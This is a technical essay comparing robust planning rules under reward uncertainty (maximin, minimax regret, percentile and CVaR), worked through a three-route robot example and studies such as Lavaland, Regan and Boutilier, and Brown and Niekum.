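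Suppose two unfamiliar terrains are each independently harmful with probability 0.10, and the robot draws 50 independent samples. There is about a 99% chance that each terrain is harmful in at least one sample, but only about a 39% chance that both are harmful in the same sample. The whole-trajectory version can also miss a danger if the one sample in which lava is harmful assigns the target a very high reward, because the total for a route through lava may still look good. The per-step version instead combines the worst sampled value for lava with the worst sampled value for the target.

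If this explanation is right, the per-step version is useful in practice because it partly makes up for poor sampling. That doesn't mean an agent with an accurate posterior should plan against combinations of rewards that are very unlikely under that posterior. The two versions agree in the three-route example because the lava hypothesis has the lowest weight, or ties for the lowest, on every feature.

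### The Lavaland experiments

In Lavaland, the robot should cross a grid to a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava, but the training map has no lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generated random maps in which neighbouring cells tend to have the same terrain. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

There were four variants. Two gave the robot features that identify the terrain directly, with a proxy reward chosen at random:

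- In the side-effects variant, the robot had one indicator for each type of terrain, including lava.
- In the reward-hacking variant, the robot had two sensors with three indicators each. The sensors always agreed in training. On the test map, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.

The reward-hacking variant shows why planning for the minimum reward over samples can help. Because the two sensors agreed in training, the posterior includes some reward functions that rely on one sensor to identify the target and some that rely on the other. A lava cell that only one sensor identifies as the target gets a high reward under some of these functions but a low reward under others, so its minimum is low. The robot instead goes to the real target, which both sensors identify and which therefore gets a high reward under all of them.

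In the other two variants, the robot had no indicator for lava. Each terrain type instead produced random observations with 50 dimensions, drawn from its own Gaussian distribution. The designer wanted rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and specified them in one of two ways:

- In the raw-observation variant, she fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 sampled observations of grass, dirt and target.
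- In the classifier variant, she trained a classifier to label each cell as grass, dirt or target, and attached the rewards to its outputs.

The experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. It compared a robot that optimised the proxy literally with robots that approximated a posterior in one of two ways and planned for the worst sample from it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the shares in a bar chart but give no percentages. The cautious robots entered lava less often than the literal robot in both variants with terrain indicators. The pattern was essentially the same with raw observations, where the robot avoided lava even though it had no feature for lava. The classifier variant was much harder for every method. The classifier had three labels, none of them for lava, so it had a good chance of labelling at least one lava cell as the target. Inference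 was also harder because the classifier transforms the observations non-linearly before the reward applies.

These results support combining inference with maximin, but they don't show how much each contributes, because the main comparison had no robot that inferred the same posterior and then averaged over it. The measure also doesn't penalize failing to reach the target, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. The paper acknowledges that this kind of caution can keep a robot away from good surprises as well as bad ones.

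Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the planning method through an earlier internal comparison. They tried the whole-trajectory and per-step minimum, each with three different reference points for the reward, on the side-effects and reward-hacking features. The choice between the two minimums made the biggest difference, and they used the best-performing method in the main experiment. The results for the side-effects and reward-hacking variants may therefore somewhat overstate the method's performance, because it was chosen for doing best on the same kinds of features. The variants with 50-dimensional observations are a fairer test because they played no part in the selection.

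### The number of samples

A planner that works from samples guards against the worst reward function it happens to draw, which need not be the worst one it considers possible. If the robot in the three-route example draws no lava sample, the shortcut has the highest return under every hypothesis it sees, so it takes the shortcut. If it draws even one, it stays put. The chance of drawing at least one lava sample in N independent draws is 1 − 0.95ᴺ:

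| Samples | Chance of at least one lava sample | Chance of taking the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 50 | 92% | 8% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

Two robots with the same posterior and the same 10-sample planner can therefore behave in opposite ways. The number of samples determines how cautious the robot is, as well as how the planner trades accuracy against computing time. With 2,000 samples, the robot has an 86% chance of drawing a one-in-a-thousand hypothesis, and that single sample can decide its route.

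Sampling reward functions from a posterior weakens the argument that maximin needs no trusted probabilities. The planner never multiplies a return by a probability, but the posterior determines which reward functions are likely to appear in the sample. If the posterior gives lava far too low a probability, a sampled maximin planner will probably miss it too. An explicit list, like the possible sensor placements of McMahan and colleagues, avoids this problem when somebody can write one.

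For a policy fixed in advance, the chance that one more independently sampled reward function gives a lower return than all N earlier ones is at most 1/(N + 1), or 1% with 99 samples. The guarantee is weaker if the planner chose the policy because it did well on those same samples, a case covered by a theory called the scenario approach. *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models* (2023) states its main theorem for convex problems with a unique solution. With enough independent samples, the solution has less than a chosen probability ε of violating a new constraint from the same distribution, at a chosen level of confidence. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) applies the idea to policies, where a violation means falling short of the promised performance in a newly drawn environment.

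*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that the required number of samples depends on the number of decision variables. The linear programme above has a variable for every state and action, so the general bound can require a great many samples on a large grid. The theorem also assumes independent samples. Consecutive samples from Markov chain Monte Carlo tend to be similar, so 1,000 of them may offer much less protection than 1,000 independent ones.

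Drawing more samples isn't a complete solution, because under some priors the worst sample keeps getting worse. Suppose the weight of an unfamiliar cell has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. On average, the lowest weight is about −7.7 in 10 samples, −12.5 in 100 and −16.2 in 1,000. If crossing the cell saves 10 steps, each with a reward of −1, a robot with 10 samples will usually cross it and a robot with 1,000 will almost always go around, even though both have the same beliefs about the cell. An averaging planner's estimate converges as it draws more samples, but the maximin planner's worst case does not, because the Gaussian has no lower bound.

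The robot in the three-route example never takes the known path, however many samples it draws. It stays put if the samples include lava and takes the shortcut if they don't. Yet the known path would earn 6 or 4 in the two more likely cases and lose only 1 in the third.

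## Minimising the largest regret

Minimax regret sends the robot down the known path. Regret is the gap between a route's return and the best return available under the same reward hypothesis. If the terrain is harmless, the shortcut earns 9 and the known path earns 6, so the known path has a regret of 3. The regrets in the three-route example are:

| Route | Harmless | Valuable | Lava | Largest regret |
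|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 9 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Known path | 3 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The known path is never the best of the three, but it is never more than 8 worse than the best. Staying put can be 12 worse and the shortcut 20 worse. (Comparing these numbers assumes that all the hypotheses measure reward on the same scale.)

Regan and Boutilier define the rule in three stages. Let x be the visitation frequencies of a policy, so that its return under a reward function r is r · x, and let R be the set of reward functions that are still possible. Then

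regret(x, r) = max over policies y of (r · y) − r · x

largest regret(x) = max over r in R of regret(x, r)

minimax regret = min over x of largest regret(x)

Minimising the largest regret is another game against an adversary, who now picks both a reward function and a rival policy. If the planner chooses the known path, the adversary picks the valuable hypothesis as the reward function and the shortcut as the rival policy. Savage suggested this criterion, though his axioms support averaging, and Regan and Boutilier note that he did not endorse it. Some methods measure the shortfall from a demonstrator's return instead of the best possible return.

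### Avoidable losses

Regan and Boutilier prefer regret to maximin because a reward function counts against a policy only if another policy would have done better under that same function. Suppose we add a hypothesis under which every route, including staying put, returns −50. Each of the three routes now has a lowest return of −50, so maximin ranks them equally. Every route has a regret of 0 under the new hypothesis, so their largest regrets don't change and minimax regret still selects the known path.

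If a policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever reward function in R is the true one. This guarantee limits how far the policy's return can fall below the best achievable, whereas maximin bounds the return itself. A policy with a small regret can still have a terrible return if every alternative is terrible too.

Like maximin, the rule ignores the posterior probabilities. The valuable hypothesis would determine the known path's largest regret even if its probability were one in a million. A planner that works from samples therefore still depends on which hypotheses it draws. If none of the samples is the lava hypothesis, the robot takes the shortcut, as it would under maximin. If the samples include the lava hypothesis and at least one other, it takes the known path, whereas under maximin it would stay put.

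Minimax regret brings back the difficulty with symmetric priors that maximin avoids. Suppose an unfamiliar cell has a weight of either +22 or −22, and crossing it saves three steps. If the robot goes around, its regret could be 25, the 22 it gave up plus the three extra steps. If it crosses, its regret could be only 19, because the saved steps offset part of the loss. The robot therefore crosses, as an averaging robot would. Drawing more samples doesn't change this. With the Gaussian prior from the previous section, the highest and lowest samples are on average equally far from zero, so the saved steps nearly always tip the choice towards crossing. A designer who adopted maximin to keep a robot off unknown ground would lose that protection by switching to minimax regret.

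If the robot can choose at random, it can lower its largest regret further. Let p be the probability of taking the shortcut instead of the known path. The expected regret is then 8(1 − p) if the terrain is valuable and 1 + 19p if it is lava. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 7/27 (about 26%), where both are about 5.9. The definition above allows such mixtures because x can be the visitation frequencies of a randomised policy. However, 5.9 is an average over the robot's random choice, and a robot that takes the shortcut still has a regret of 20 if the terrain is lava.

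### Computing the policy

With a finite list of reward hypotheses, the calculation is fairly easy. The planner first solves an ordinary planning problem for each hypothesis rᵢ to find the best possible return, Vᵢ. It then solves one linear programme, with the same flow constraints on x as in the maximin programme:

minimise δ

subject to Vᵢ − rᵢ · x ≤ δ for every i

With 2,000 posterior samples, that means 2,000 planning problems and one linear programme.

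Regan and Boutilier work on a harder version, in which R contains every reward function that satisfies a set of linear constraints, such as an upper and a lower bound on the reward of each action in each state. The largest regret always occurs at a corner of this region, but 50 separately bounded rewards give 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵. Listing them all is hopeless, so the algorithm adds constraints only as it needs them:

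1. The master problem is the linear programme above with only a few pairs of reward functions and rival policies. It produces a policy x and a provisional value of δ.
2. The subproblem searches the whole of R for the reward function and rival policy that give x the largest regret.
3. If that regret equals δ, x is optimal and the algorithm stops. If it is larger, the algorithm adds the new pair to the master problem and returns to the first step.

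The three-route example, with randomising allowed, illustrates these steps. Suppose the master problem begins with only the harmless hypothesis. Its solution is the shortcut, with δ = 0. The subproblem yields a regret of 20 for the shortcut under the lava hypothesis, so the algorithm adds that hypothesis to the master problem. The next solution takes the known path 91% of the time and the shortcut 9% of the time, with δ = 2.7. The subproblem then yields a regret of 7.3 under the valuable hypothesis. After the algorithm adds that hypothesis, the solution is the 74% to 26% mixture, with δ = 5.9. The subproblem yields no larger regret, so the algorithm stops.

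Here the algorithm needed every hypothesis, but in Regan and Boutilier's experiments it usually needed few constraints. Almost all the computing time went into the subproblem, which is difficult because both the reward function and the rival policy are unknown, and the rival's return multiplies one by the other. Regan and Boutilier remove this product with a mixed-integer programme, a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. For every state s and action a, a variable I(s,a) is 1 if the rival takes that action there and 0 if it does not. The central constraint is

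V(s) ≤ Q(s,a) + M × (1 − I(s,a))

where V(s) is the rival's return from state s, Q(s,a) is its return if it starts with action a, and M is a large constant. If I(s,a) is 1, the last term disappears and V(s) cannot exceed the return from the chosen action. If I(s,a) is 0, the constraint is too loose to matter. The rest of the problem is linear, but the solver may have to try a huge number of combinations of ones and zeros.

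Exact solutions were feasible only for small problems, so Regan and Boutilier also tried letting I(s,a) take fractional values. This was far faster, and the average error in the minimax regret was well under 10%. However, the algorithm may no longer converge, and its answer is only a lower bound on the true minimax regret.

### Why planning backwards fails

Ordinary planners work backwards one step at a time, so they don't have to search over whole policies. Regan and Boutilier argue that this doesn't seem to work for regret, because it would let the adversary choose the rewards separately at each step.

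In the mud and gravel example from the previous section, sample A gives mud −10 and gravel 0, and sample B gives the reverse. If a third sample, C, gives −8 for each, and the detour always returns −12, then crossing both cells returns −10, −10 and −16 under A, B and C. Crossing has a largest regret of 4, under sample C, and the detour has a largest regret of 2, under A and B, so the robot should take the detour. A step-by-step calculation could combine the mud value from one sample with the gravel value from another, which makes totals as low as −20 and as high as 0 seem possible. Crossing then appears to have a largest regret of 8 and the detour 12, so the robot crosses.

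Under maximin, taking a separate minimum at each step can only lower a route's estimated return. Under regret, the same shortcut can make a robot take too much risk, because it can also inflate the estimated return of the route the robot rejected. An exact recursion exists when the uncertainties are independent, but uncertainties about a reward function usually aren't, since terrain that is harmful in one cell is also harmful in the next.

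Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2017) instead replace the objective with short-sighted versions of regret that dynamic programming and a related method, policy iteration, can optimise. On two benchmark problems, they found that optimising these versions worked better than optimising regret directly.

### Hardness and nondominated policies

Xu and Mannor (2009) proved in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* that computing a minimax regret policy is NP-hard, which helps explain why the subproblem is slow. Maximin over the same kind of region is much easier, because finding the reward function that gives a fixed policy the lowest return is a linear problem.

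Much of the later work relies on nondominated policies, which are optimal for at least one reward function in R. A rival policy that produces the largest regret must be nondominated, since the adversary compares the agent with the best policy for some reward function. In the three-route example, staying put is best under the lava hypothesis, and the shortcut is best under the other two. If R also includes weighted averages of the hypotheses, the known path is also nondominated. For example, if the reward function is 80% harmless and 20% lava, the known path returns 4.6 and the shortcut returns 3.2.

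*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) uses this fact to replace the mixed-integer programme with small linear programmes, one for each nondominated policy. Each linear programme finds the reward function that gives its policy the greatest advantage over the agent's current policy. The largest of these advantages is the largest regret. On small random problems, this took roughly a tenth as long as the mixed-integer version.

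The planner first has to find the nondominated policies. Regan and Boutilier's algorithm, πWitness, starts with one policy that is optimal for an arbitrarily chosen reward function. It then tries changing that policy's action in a single state, and uses a linear programme to check whether any reward function makes the changed policy better than every policy found so far. If one does, the algorithm adds the optimal policy for that reward function to the set and continues. When no such change helps under any reward function, the set is complete.

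The number of nondominated policies depends much more on how many separate quantities determine the reward than on the size of the environment. With a two-dimensional reward, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number from about 3 to 11. In problems with 64 states, the averages for different reward dimensions were:

| Reward dimension | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
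| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A linear reward with a handful of features is therefore manageable, whereas a separate unknown reward for every state quickly becomes unmanageable.

A planner can also use only some of the nondominated policies. If the best policy in the subset is always within ε of the optimum, the estimate of minimax regret is too low by at most ε, and the resulting policy's largest regret is within 2ε of the smallest possible. On problems with 256 states and six reward dimensions, 500 policies brought the relative error below 2%. Finding them took just under two hours, but each minimax regret calculation then took less than half a second.

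Oh and Kim (2011), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, found a faster way to build the set. Each nondominated policy is optimal throughout one region of the space of reward functions, and flat boundaries separate these regions. The algorithm starts in one region, calculates that region's boundaries, and solves an ordinary planning problem just across each boundary to find the best policy there. It repeats this until it finds no new regions. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, while the running time of πWitness grows faster because its linear programmes become larger as the set grows.

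Oh and Kim's approximate version follows random straight lines through the space instead of visiting every neighbour. On problems with 64 states, four reward dimensions and about 10,700 nondominated policies, it brought the error in minimax regret below 1% in 33 seconds. Approximate πWitness did not reach that accuracy within its 20-minute limit. But every method of this kind is limited by the size of the full set of nondominated policies, which can be as large as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states.

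### Choosing which questions to ask

An agent may be able to ask a person about the reward before it acts. The largest regret is then useful because it is the most that further information could improve the agent's policy. If it is zero, further questions are pointless, even if much of the reward function is still unknown.

Regan and Boutilier use questions of the form "is the reward for this action in this state at least b?" A person who finds it hard to put a number on a reward can answer by comparing a certain outcome with a gamble. The agent sets b halfway between the current bounds, so either answer halves the interval. To choose which reward to ask about, it multiplies the width of each reward's interval by how often its own policy or the adversary's policy takes that action in that state, whichever is higher, and picks the reward with the highest product. Rewards that neither policy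 would collect have a product of zero.

This method finds the right question immediately when applied to feature weights in the three-route example. The robot's policy is the known path and the rival is the shortcut. The target's weight lies between 5 and 12, a range of 7, and the unfamiliar cell's lies between −22 and 5, a range of 27. Both routes reach the target once and the shortcut crosses the cell once, so the robot asks whether the cell is worth at least −8.5. It takes the shortcut if the answer is yes and stays put if the answer is no, with zero regret in either case. A maximin robot that chose its questions by the visitation frequencies of its own policy would have no reason to ask about the target or the unfamiliar cell, because it would plan to stay put, which visits neither.

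In their first experiment, Regan and Boutilier tested the method on 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The largest regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The policy was already nearly optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the rest served to prove it. Most of the reward function was still uncertain at the end, when the combined width of the intervals was 68% of its original value. A simpler strategy that always halved the widest interval reduced the combined width to 16% but lowered regret more slowly.

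After the first few questions, regret-based questioning produced policies with higher guaranteed returns than the maximin agents did, even though maximin maximises guaranteed return directly. It did better because its questions removed more of the relevant uncertainty.

In the second experiment, a controller had to divide three units of resource between two servers as demand changed. The problem had 90 states, 10 actions and 900 rewards. Answering a question about the value of an allocation takes a lot of optimisation and simulation, so it helps to ask few questions. The largest regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. These covered about 12% of the rewards, compared with just over 68% for a maximin agent that chose its questions in a similar way.

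These results assume that every answer is correct. One wrong answer can remove the true reward function from R, and a regret of zero then no longer guarantees that the policy is optimal. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to later work. The questions also concern immediate rewards, which people tend to confuse with long-term value.

As the answers shrink R, some policies stop being optimal for any remaining reward function. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier prune these policies during questioning and replace them with new ones, which keeps the calculation fast while its accuracy improves. They also developed a way to build the initial set of policies with a known error bound, by adding the policy that helps most at the corner where the current set does worst. In their tests, 500 policies brought the bound below 1% of its starting value.

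### Regret over environments

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to a different kind of uncertainty. It studies goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In one example, a mouse is trained to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

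They call each maze a level. In a distinguishing level, a policy that is optimal for the wrong goal can fall more than a fixed amount C short of the best return for the true goal. Their first theorem covers training that maximises average return but stops within ε of the best average, where returns lie between 0 and 1. If at most a share ε of the training levels are distinguishing, this training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. For instance, if the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner has an average return at most 0.01 below the best. If a share β of the levels after deployment are distinguishing, such a policy's average return there can be more than β × C below the best.

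The second theorem covers minimax regret, where an adversary chooses the levels. Any policy whose largest expected regret is within ε of the smallest possible also has a return within ε of the best on every mixture of those levels, including the mixture that occurs after deployment. For example, a mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is not where the mouse goes, and the adversary will choose those mazes.

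The second theorem is strong because the policy can observe which level it is in. A single policy can go to the cheese in every maze, so the minimum largest regret is zero. A robot that is uncertain about its reward function can't observe which hypothesis is true. In the three-route example, its largest regret is at least 8 without randomising and at least 5.9 with it, so staying within ε of the minimum is a much weaker guarantee.

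Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three training methods in three small grid environments: one with cheese in the corner, one with cheese on a dish, and one where a mouse collects keys to open chests. Domain randomisation draws levels from a fixed distribution. Prioritised level replay keeps a buffer of levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same and also randomly edits the levels in its buffer.

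With domain randomisation, agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner and keys environments unless at least about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing, while 1% was enough in the dish environment. The regret-based methods generally needed fewer distinguishing levels, and all of them succeeded with 1% in the corner environment. In the dish environment, domain randomisation was still less robust after 1.5 billion training steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

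The results depended heavily on how well the method could estimate regret. The best combination was ACCEL with an exact calculation of each level's highest possible return, which worked in all three environments even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Such a calculation is rarely possible in real applications, so the practical alternative is to compare the agent's current return with the highest return it has achieved on that level. In the keys environment, an agent seldom earns a high return on a distinguishing level by chance, so this estimate is too low, and ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation. The regret-based methods also failed when distinguishing levels were very rare or absent, unless the edits could create new ones.

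Maximin clearly failed in the same study when the researchers replaced the regret-maximising adversary with one that minimises the agent's return. In the corner environment, this adversary filled most of its buffer (about 80% for most training distributions) with mazes in which walls completely block the cheese. Only about 18% of ordinary training mazes are impossible. No policy can get any reward in an impossible maze, so the agent learns nothing there, and it performed badly even in ordinary mazes. An adversary that maximises regret doesn't favour impossible mazes, because their regret is zero. This matches Regan and Boutilier's argument about avoidable losses.

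However, these results all assume that the reward signal reliably reflects the true goal in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases, and leave that problem to future work. In Lavaland, their assumption would mean training the robot on lava with a reward function that correctly penalises lava, which is the information the designer failed to provide. The study is good evidence for using regret to choose training environments, but it doesn't test what an agent should do when the reward function is unknown.

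### Adding an option that the robot does not choose

Minimax regret has an awkward property that averaging and maximin do not share: a new option can change the agent's choice between the old ones. Suppose the robot gains the ability to fence off the unfamiliar terrain. The fence returns −10 if the terrain is harmless, because it wastes effort. It returns 0 if the terrain is valuable, because the protection just covers the cost, and 15 if the terrain is lava, because it keeps other robots out. The best returns under the three hypotheses are now 9, 12 and 15, and the regrets become:

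| Option | Harmless | Valuable | Lava | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 9 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Known path | 3 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Build the fence | 19 | 12 | 0 | 19 |

The robot now stays put instead of taking the known path, even though it doesn't build the fence and the returns of the other three options haven't changed. An averaging robot would still take the shortcut, and a maximin robot would still stay put.

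Staying put wins when all four options are available, but it loses to both the known path and the fence in pairwise comparisons. When the known path is the only alternative, staying put has a largest regret of 6, compared with 1 for the path. When the fence is the only alternative, the largest regrets are 15 for staying put and 10 for the fence. A robot that narrowed down its options two at a time would therefore never choose to stay put.

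Randomising does not remove the dependence either. If the robot cannot build the fence, the best mixture takes the known path 74% of the time and the shortcut 26% of the time. If it can, the best mixture takes the known path 58% of the time, builds the fence 41% of the time and takes the shortcut 1% of the time. Adding the fence as an option therefore changes the odds of taking the known path rather than the shortcut from about 3 to 1 to about 60 to 1.

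A defender of minimax regret can reply that the fence is relevant even if the robot never builds it. Before the fence was available, a robot on the known path could lose at most 1 by being wrong about lava, because nothing better than 0 was possible. Now it could miss a return of 15. If the rule is meant to limit avoidable losses, it should respond when those losses change. The property of nondominated policies also limits the problem, since a new option can change the regrets only if it is the best under at least one reward function in R. And in a planning problem, the environment fixes the set of policies, so the robot doesn't choose from a different set each time it plans.

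I find the reply convincing when somebody will judge the agent against the best it could have done, as an auditor might. It is weaker if the returns already measure everything that matters. Adding the fence raises the regret of both staying put and taking the known path by 15 under the lava hypothesis, without giving the robot any information about which is better. The menu is also less fixed than the defence suggests. Designers give robots new tools and remove old ones, and a planner that uses only some of the nondominated policies to save time has already shortened the menu.

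## Percentile and tail-average objectives

Under both maximin and minimax regret, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million can determine the robot's route. Averaging accounts for the probabilities, but a designer who wants more caution has to change the returns. Percentile and tail-average objectives use the posterior probabilities and let the designer set the level of caution. Brown and colleagues motivate this with two examples. A self-driving car that detects an unknown object in the road should treat it as a hazard, because a mistake could be catastrophic. A mistake by a robot vacuum cleaner on an unfamiliar floor pattern would do much less harm.

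### The percentile objective

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied rules that judge a policy by the return it reaches with a chosen probability. At a confidence level of 90%, the planner solves:

maximise y over all policies

subject to P(return ≥ y) ≥ 0.90

The probability comes from the reward posterior. The highest y that a given policy can guarantee at the chosen confidence level is called its value at risk in finance. At a confidence level of 100%, the rule becomes maximin.

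In the three-route example, the shortcut returns at least 9 with probability 0.95, so its value at 90% confidence is 9. The known path returns at least 4 with probability 0.95 but at least 6 with probability only 0.80, so its value is 4. Staying put has a value of 0, so the robot takes the shortcut. It would still do so even if the return under the lava hypothesis were −20 million, because that hypothesis falls entirely within the 10% of the posterior that the rule leaves out.

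The robot takes the shortcut at every confidence level up to 95%. Above that, it stays put, because staying put has a value of 0 and the other two options have values of −1 and −20. The robot never takes the known path, so raising the confidence level doesn't make it gradually more careful.

The calculation is easy if the feature weights have a joint Gaussian distribution. A policy's return is then Gaussian too, and

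value at 90% confidence = m · μ − 1.28 √(μᵀΣμ)

where m is the vector of mean weights, μ holds the policy's feature counts, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights. The rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average return, and standard solvers for convex problems can maximise the result quickly. Take the unfamiliar cell from the section on maximin, whose weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and suppose again that crossing it saves ten steps. Compared with going around, crossing is worth 10 − 1.28 × 5 = 3.6 at 90% confidence and 10 − 2.33 × 5 = −1.6 at 99%. The robot therefore crosses at 90% and goes around at 99%. Under maximin, its route depended on how many samples it happened to draw, whereas here it depends on a number that the designer chose.

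For general distributions the problem is NP-hard. The difficulty is deciding which hypotheses to leave out. With 2,000 equally weighted samples and a confidence level of 90%, there are more than 10²⁸⁰ ways to pick the 200 that don't count. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, turn such problems into mixed-integer programmes. In the simpler case where only the rewards are uncertain, the programme amounts to:

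maximise y

subject to rᵢ · x ≥ y − M × bᵢ for every hypothesis i

Σ pᵢbᵢ ≤ 0.10

As before, x holds the visitation frequencies, which must satisfy the usual flow constraints. Each bᵢ is 1 if the planner leaves out hypothesis i and 0 otherwise, and M is a constant large enough to cancel the first constraint when bᵢ is 1. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz apply their version to stocks of relief supplies during a slow disaster such as a drought or a war. The percentile there is the smallest budget that covers the expected costs with, say, 95% probability. In their model, both the costs and the transition probabilities are uncertain, and in that setting even maximising the average is NP-hard.

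Maximising a percentile of return can also lead a robot to avoid spreading its risks. Suppose two unfamiliar terrains each have an independent 6% chance of being harmful, and the return is −20 on a harmful terrain and 0 on a safe one. A robot that always crosses the same terrain has a value of 0 at 90% confidence. If it splits its trips equally between the two, the chance that at least one is harmful is 11.6%, and the value falls to −10. The percentile objective therefore favours making every trip on one terrain, although splitting them halves the loss in nearly all the bad cases.

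### Percentile bounds on regret

Checking a given policy against a percentile is much easier than finding the best policy. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) uses such a check to assess what a robot has learned from demonstrations. Its example is a hospital robot that learns to lift patients out of bed. Before using the robot, the hospital would want an upper bound on how far its policy might fall short of the best one.

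The method draws reward functions from the posterior, calculates the policy's regret under each, and sorts the results from smallest to largest. Large regrets are bad, so the relevant percentile is a high one, such as the level that regret stays at or below with 95% posterior probability. Because a finite sample may underestimate that level, the method reads off a slightly higher rank:

rank = Nα + 1.645 √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up

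Here N is the number of samples, α is the percentile, and 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence in the estimate. With 2,000 samples and α = 0.95, the bound is the 1,916th smallest regret rather than the 1,900th. Brown and Niekum also fix the sum of the absolute weights at 1, because doubling every weight would double the regret without changing which policy is best.

They tested the bounds on 200 random grids of 81 cells, with eight types of terrain. After a single demonstration, the 95th-percentile bound exceeded the true regret by 0.94 on average. An older guarantee, based on matching feature counts, needed 23,146 demonstrations to come as close. The percentile bound was at or above the true regret in 98% of trials, averaged over different numbers of demonstrations.

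A driving test shows what the probabilities contribute. A simulated driver gave one demonstration of 100 steps, avoiding collisions and staying on the road while changing lanes at random. Brown and Niekum then compared bounds on regret for three policies:

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 95th-percentile bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
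| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last. It assumes the reward function that most penalises the biggest difference from the demonstrator's feature counts, which for the safe driver is the time spent in the right lane. The demonstrator changed lanes at random, so a reward function that depends only on lanes is very unlikely and has little effect on the percentile bound.

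The bounds failed when the posterior was too confident. In another grid test, the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. The bounds remained accurate when the robot's model treated the demonstrator as only moderately reliable, but they often fell below the true regret when it treated the demonstrator as nearly perfect.

Brown and Niekum also used these bounds to improve a policy. Their algorithm tries changing the action in one state at a time, keeps the change that most reduces the 99th percentile of regret, and stops when no single change helps. In a small grid where red cells looked somewhat worse than white ones, the resulting policy avoided red cells. This search doesn't overcome the hardness of the general problem, because it can stop at a policy that could be improved only by changing the actions in several states at once.

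A robot can also use the bound to decide when to stop requesting demonstrations. *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) describes a robot that requests them until the bound falls below a chosen limit. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same percentile to choose which demonstrations to request.

### Averaging the worst cases

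Conditional value at risk (CVaR) replaces the percentile with the average return over the share of the posterior where the policy does worst. For the known path, the worst 20% consists of the lava hypothesis (5%) and the valuable one (15%). For the shortcut, it consists of the lava hypothesis and 15 of the 80 percentage points of the harmless one:

known path: (0.05 × (−1) + 0.15 × 4) / 0.20 = 2.75

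shortcut: (0.05 × (−20) + 0.15 × 9) / 0.20 = 1.75

The robot takes the known path. Its choice changes with the share:

| Route | Worst 5% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% | Whole posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Known path | −1 | 2.75 | 4.7 | 5.35 |
| Shortcut | −20 | 1.75 | 6.1 | 8.0 |

The robot stays put for shares below 6.25%, takes the known path up to about 27%, and takes the shortcut above that. Unlike the percentile rule, CVaR at every setting depends on how bad the lava is, and it does not penalize spreading risks. With the two unfamiliar terrains, the average over the worst 10% is −12 for a robot that always crosses the same one and −10.4 for a robot that divides its trips between them.

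(Papers label these settings in opposite ways. Brown and colleagues write α = 0.95 for the worst 5%, while other work writes 0.05 for the same thing. Other researchers apply CVaR to chance in the outcomes under a single known reward function, which is a separate problem.)

To use CVaR in a planner, we need a formula that doesn't require sorting the hypotheses first, because their order depends on the policy. Let X be the policy's return under a reward function drawn from the posterior, let q be the share, and let σ be the cut-off for the worst q of returns. The average below the cut-off is σ minus the average shortfall from it:

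CVaR = σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / q

Returns above σ add nothing to the expectation. Dividing by q turns an expectation over the whole posterior into an average over the worst share.

This still requires knowing σ, but Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that the planner can simply choose the σ that makes the expression largest:

CVaR = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / q }

The maximum is at the cut-off because raising σ by a tiny amount δ increases the first term by δ and the second by δ × P(X < σ) / q. The expression therefore rises with σ while less than q of the probability lies below σ, and falls once more than q does.

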